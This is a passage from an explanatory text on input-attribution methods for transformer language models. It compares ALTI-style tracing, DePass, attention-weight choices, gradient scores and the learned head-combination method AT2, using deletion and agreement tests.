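The first two rows both add up to the neuron's output, yet "not" has a strong negative effect in one and almost none in the other. The third row shows what removing each input would do, and its entries don't add up to the output. If the inputs were +2 and −3 instead, the output would be zero, the line would be flat, and both exact methods would assign zero to both words. Yet removing "not" would raise the output to 2, so these methods give no credit to a word that switches a neuron off. In a transformer, this problem comes up at thousands of neurons in every layer.

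### Does tracing back improve explanations of language models?

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) provides an unusually direct test of whether the correction for mixing matters. The researchers compute how much the state at each position adds to the next word's score in each layer. One version of their method credits that amount entirely to the word at that position, and the other uses ALTI to divide it among the input words. With ALTI, if the states at positions two and three add 10 and 4 to the score, and a word makes up half of the state at position two and a quarter of the state at position three, the word gets 5 + 1 = 6. The version without ALTI leaves out the correction, which is equivalent to setting M to the identity matrix.

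One test in GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models compared weights that treat each position as its own input word with weights traced back to the input words. It checked both against the words that should decide a grammatical choice, such as the subject that a verb has to agree with. Overall, the two versions matched these words about equally well, and both did better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. Tracing back helped most when the deciding word was far from the verb, so for many short sentences, treating each position as its own word was good enough. However, the test measures agreement with grammar, and a model might get the verb right for other reasons.

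*DePass* uses larger models to compare two ways of choosing which tokens to mask. Hong and colleagues gave chat models a false statement together with a question, and trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in the hidden states. An earlier method, TACS, masks the tokens whose own states such a classifier labels untruthful. DePass traces the classifier's score back to the input and masks the tokens that contributed most to it. Both methods masked the same number of tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CounterFact, a set of factual statements.

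| Model | False statement, nothing masked | Masked by state (TACS) | Masked by tracing back (DePass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |

Tracing back was better for all six models on this dataset. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was better for the four Llama models and worse for the two Qwen models. These results suggest that the state that looks untruthful is often at a different position from the word that made it so. Hong and colleagues also compared DePass with attention averages, rollout and gradient methods on Llama-2-13b-chat. Removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than removing the other methods' top tokens. When they kept only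 the highest-ranked tokens, the methods performed about equally, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

Scores computed on one model are sometimes used to choose input for another. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) shortens prompts for large language models by scoring the tokens with Globenc and a related method, but it computes the scores on BERT-type encoders. A word that had little influence on the encoder might still matter to the model that answers the prompt.

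### Which weights to hold fixed

ALTI, Value Zeroing and both methods that carry one vector per token keep the attention weights at their actual values, so they miss any influence a word has by changing where the model attends. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later has "Harry" again. A head may attend to the position after the earlier "Harry" and copy "Potter" from it. With the weights fixed, these methods credit "Potter" for the prediction but give the two occurrences of "Harry" no credit for determining where the head attended.

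Mixing is part of what these methods miss here. The head can find "Potter" only because the state at that position records that the previous word was "Harry", and the head uses this information in the key, not the value. A method that follows only the values will correctly identify what the head copied but won't explain why it copied that word.

Researchers disagree about whether to hold the attention weights fixed or let them vary, and the two choices answer different questions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares two ways of passing a prediction's score backwards through the layers. AttnLRP passes some of the score through the softmax to the words that set the attention weights, while its variant CP-LRP treats the weights as constants. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) holds the weights fixed because the results looked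 more plausible. That is a weak reason, since an explanation can look plausible and still be wrong about the model. The same paper warns that its scores usually concentrate too much on the most recent token.

Gradients with respect to the input avoid this choice if they are computed through the whole network, including the attention weights. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) develops several scores based on such gradients for language models. In deletion tests on six models and two datasets, two of these scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 cases. But gradients describe the effects of small changes, so they too can miss a word that has switched a neuron off.

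Another option is to learn from deletions how much to rely on each head. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that averaging attention weights over the heads is unreliable. Their method, AT2, takes each head's weights as a separate input and learns how to combine them to predict what happens when parts of the text are removed. It performed about as well as methods that carry out many deletions for each new text, with much less computation. Removing the parts of a document that it scored as unimportant also improved answers to questions. The attention weights can change when text is deleted, so nobody has to decide what to hold fixed. AT2 doesn't estimate M, and it can succeed without showing how a word's information reached the positions that the heads attend to.
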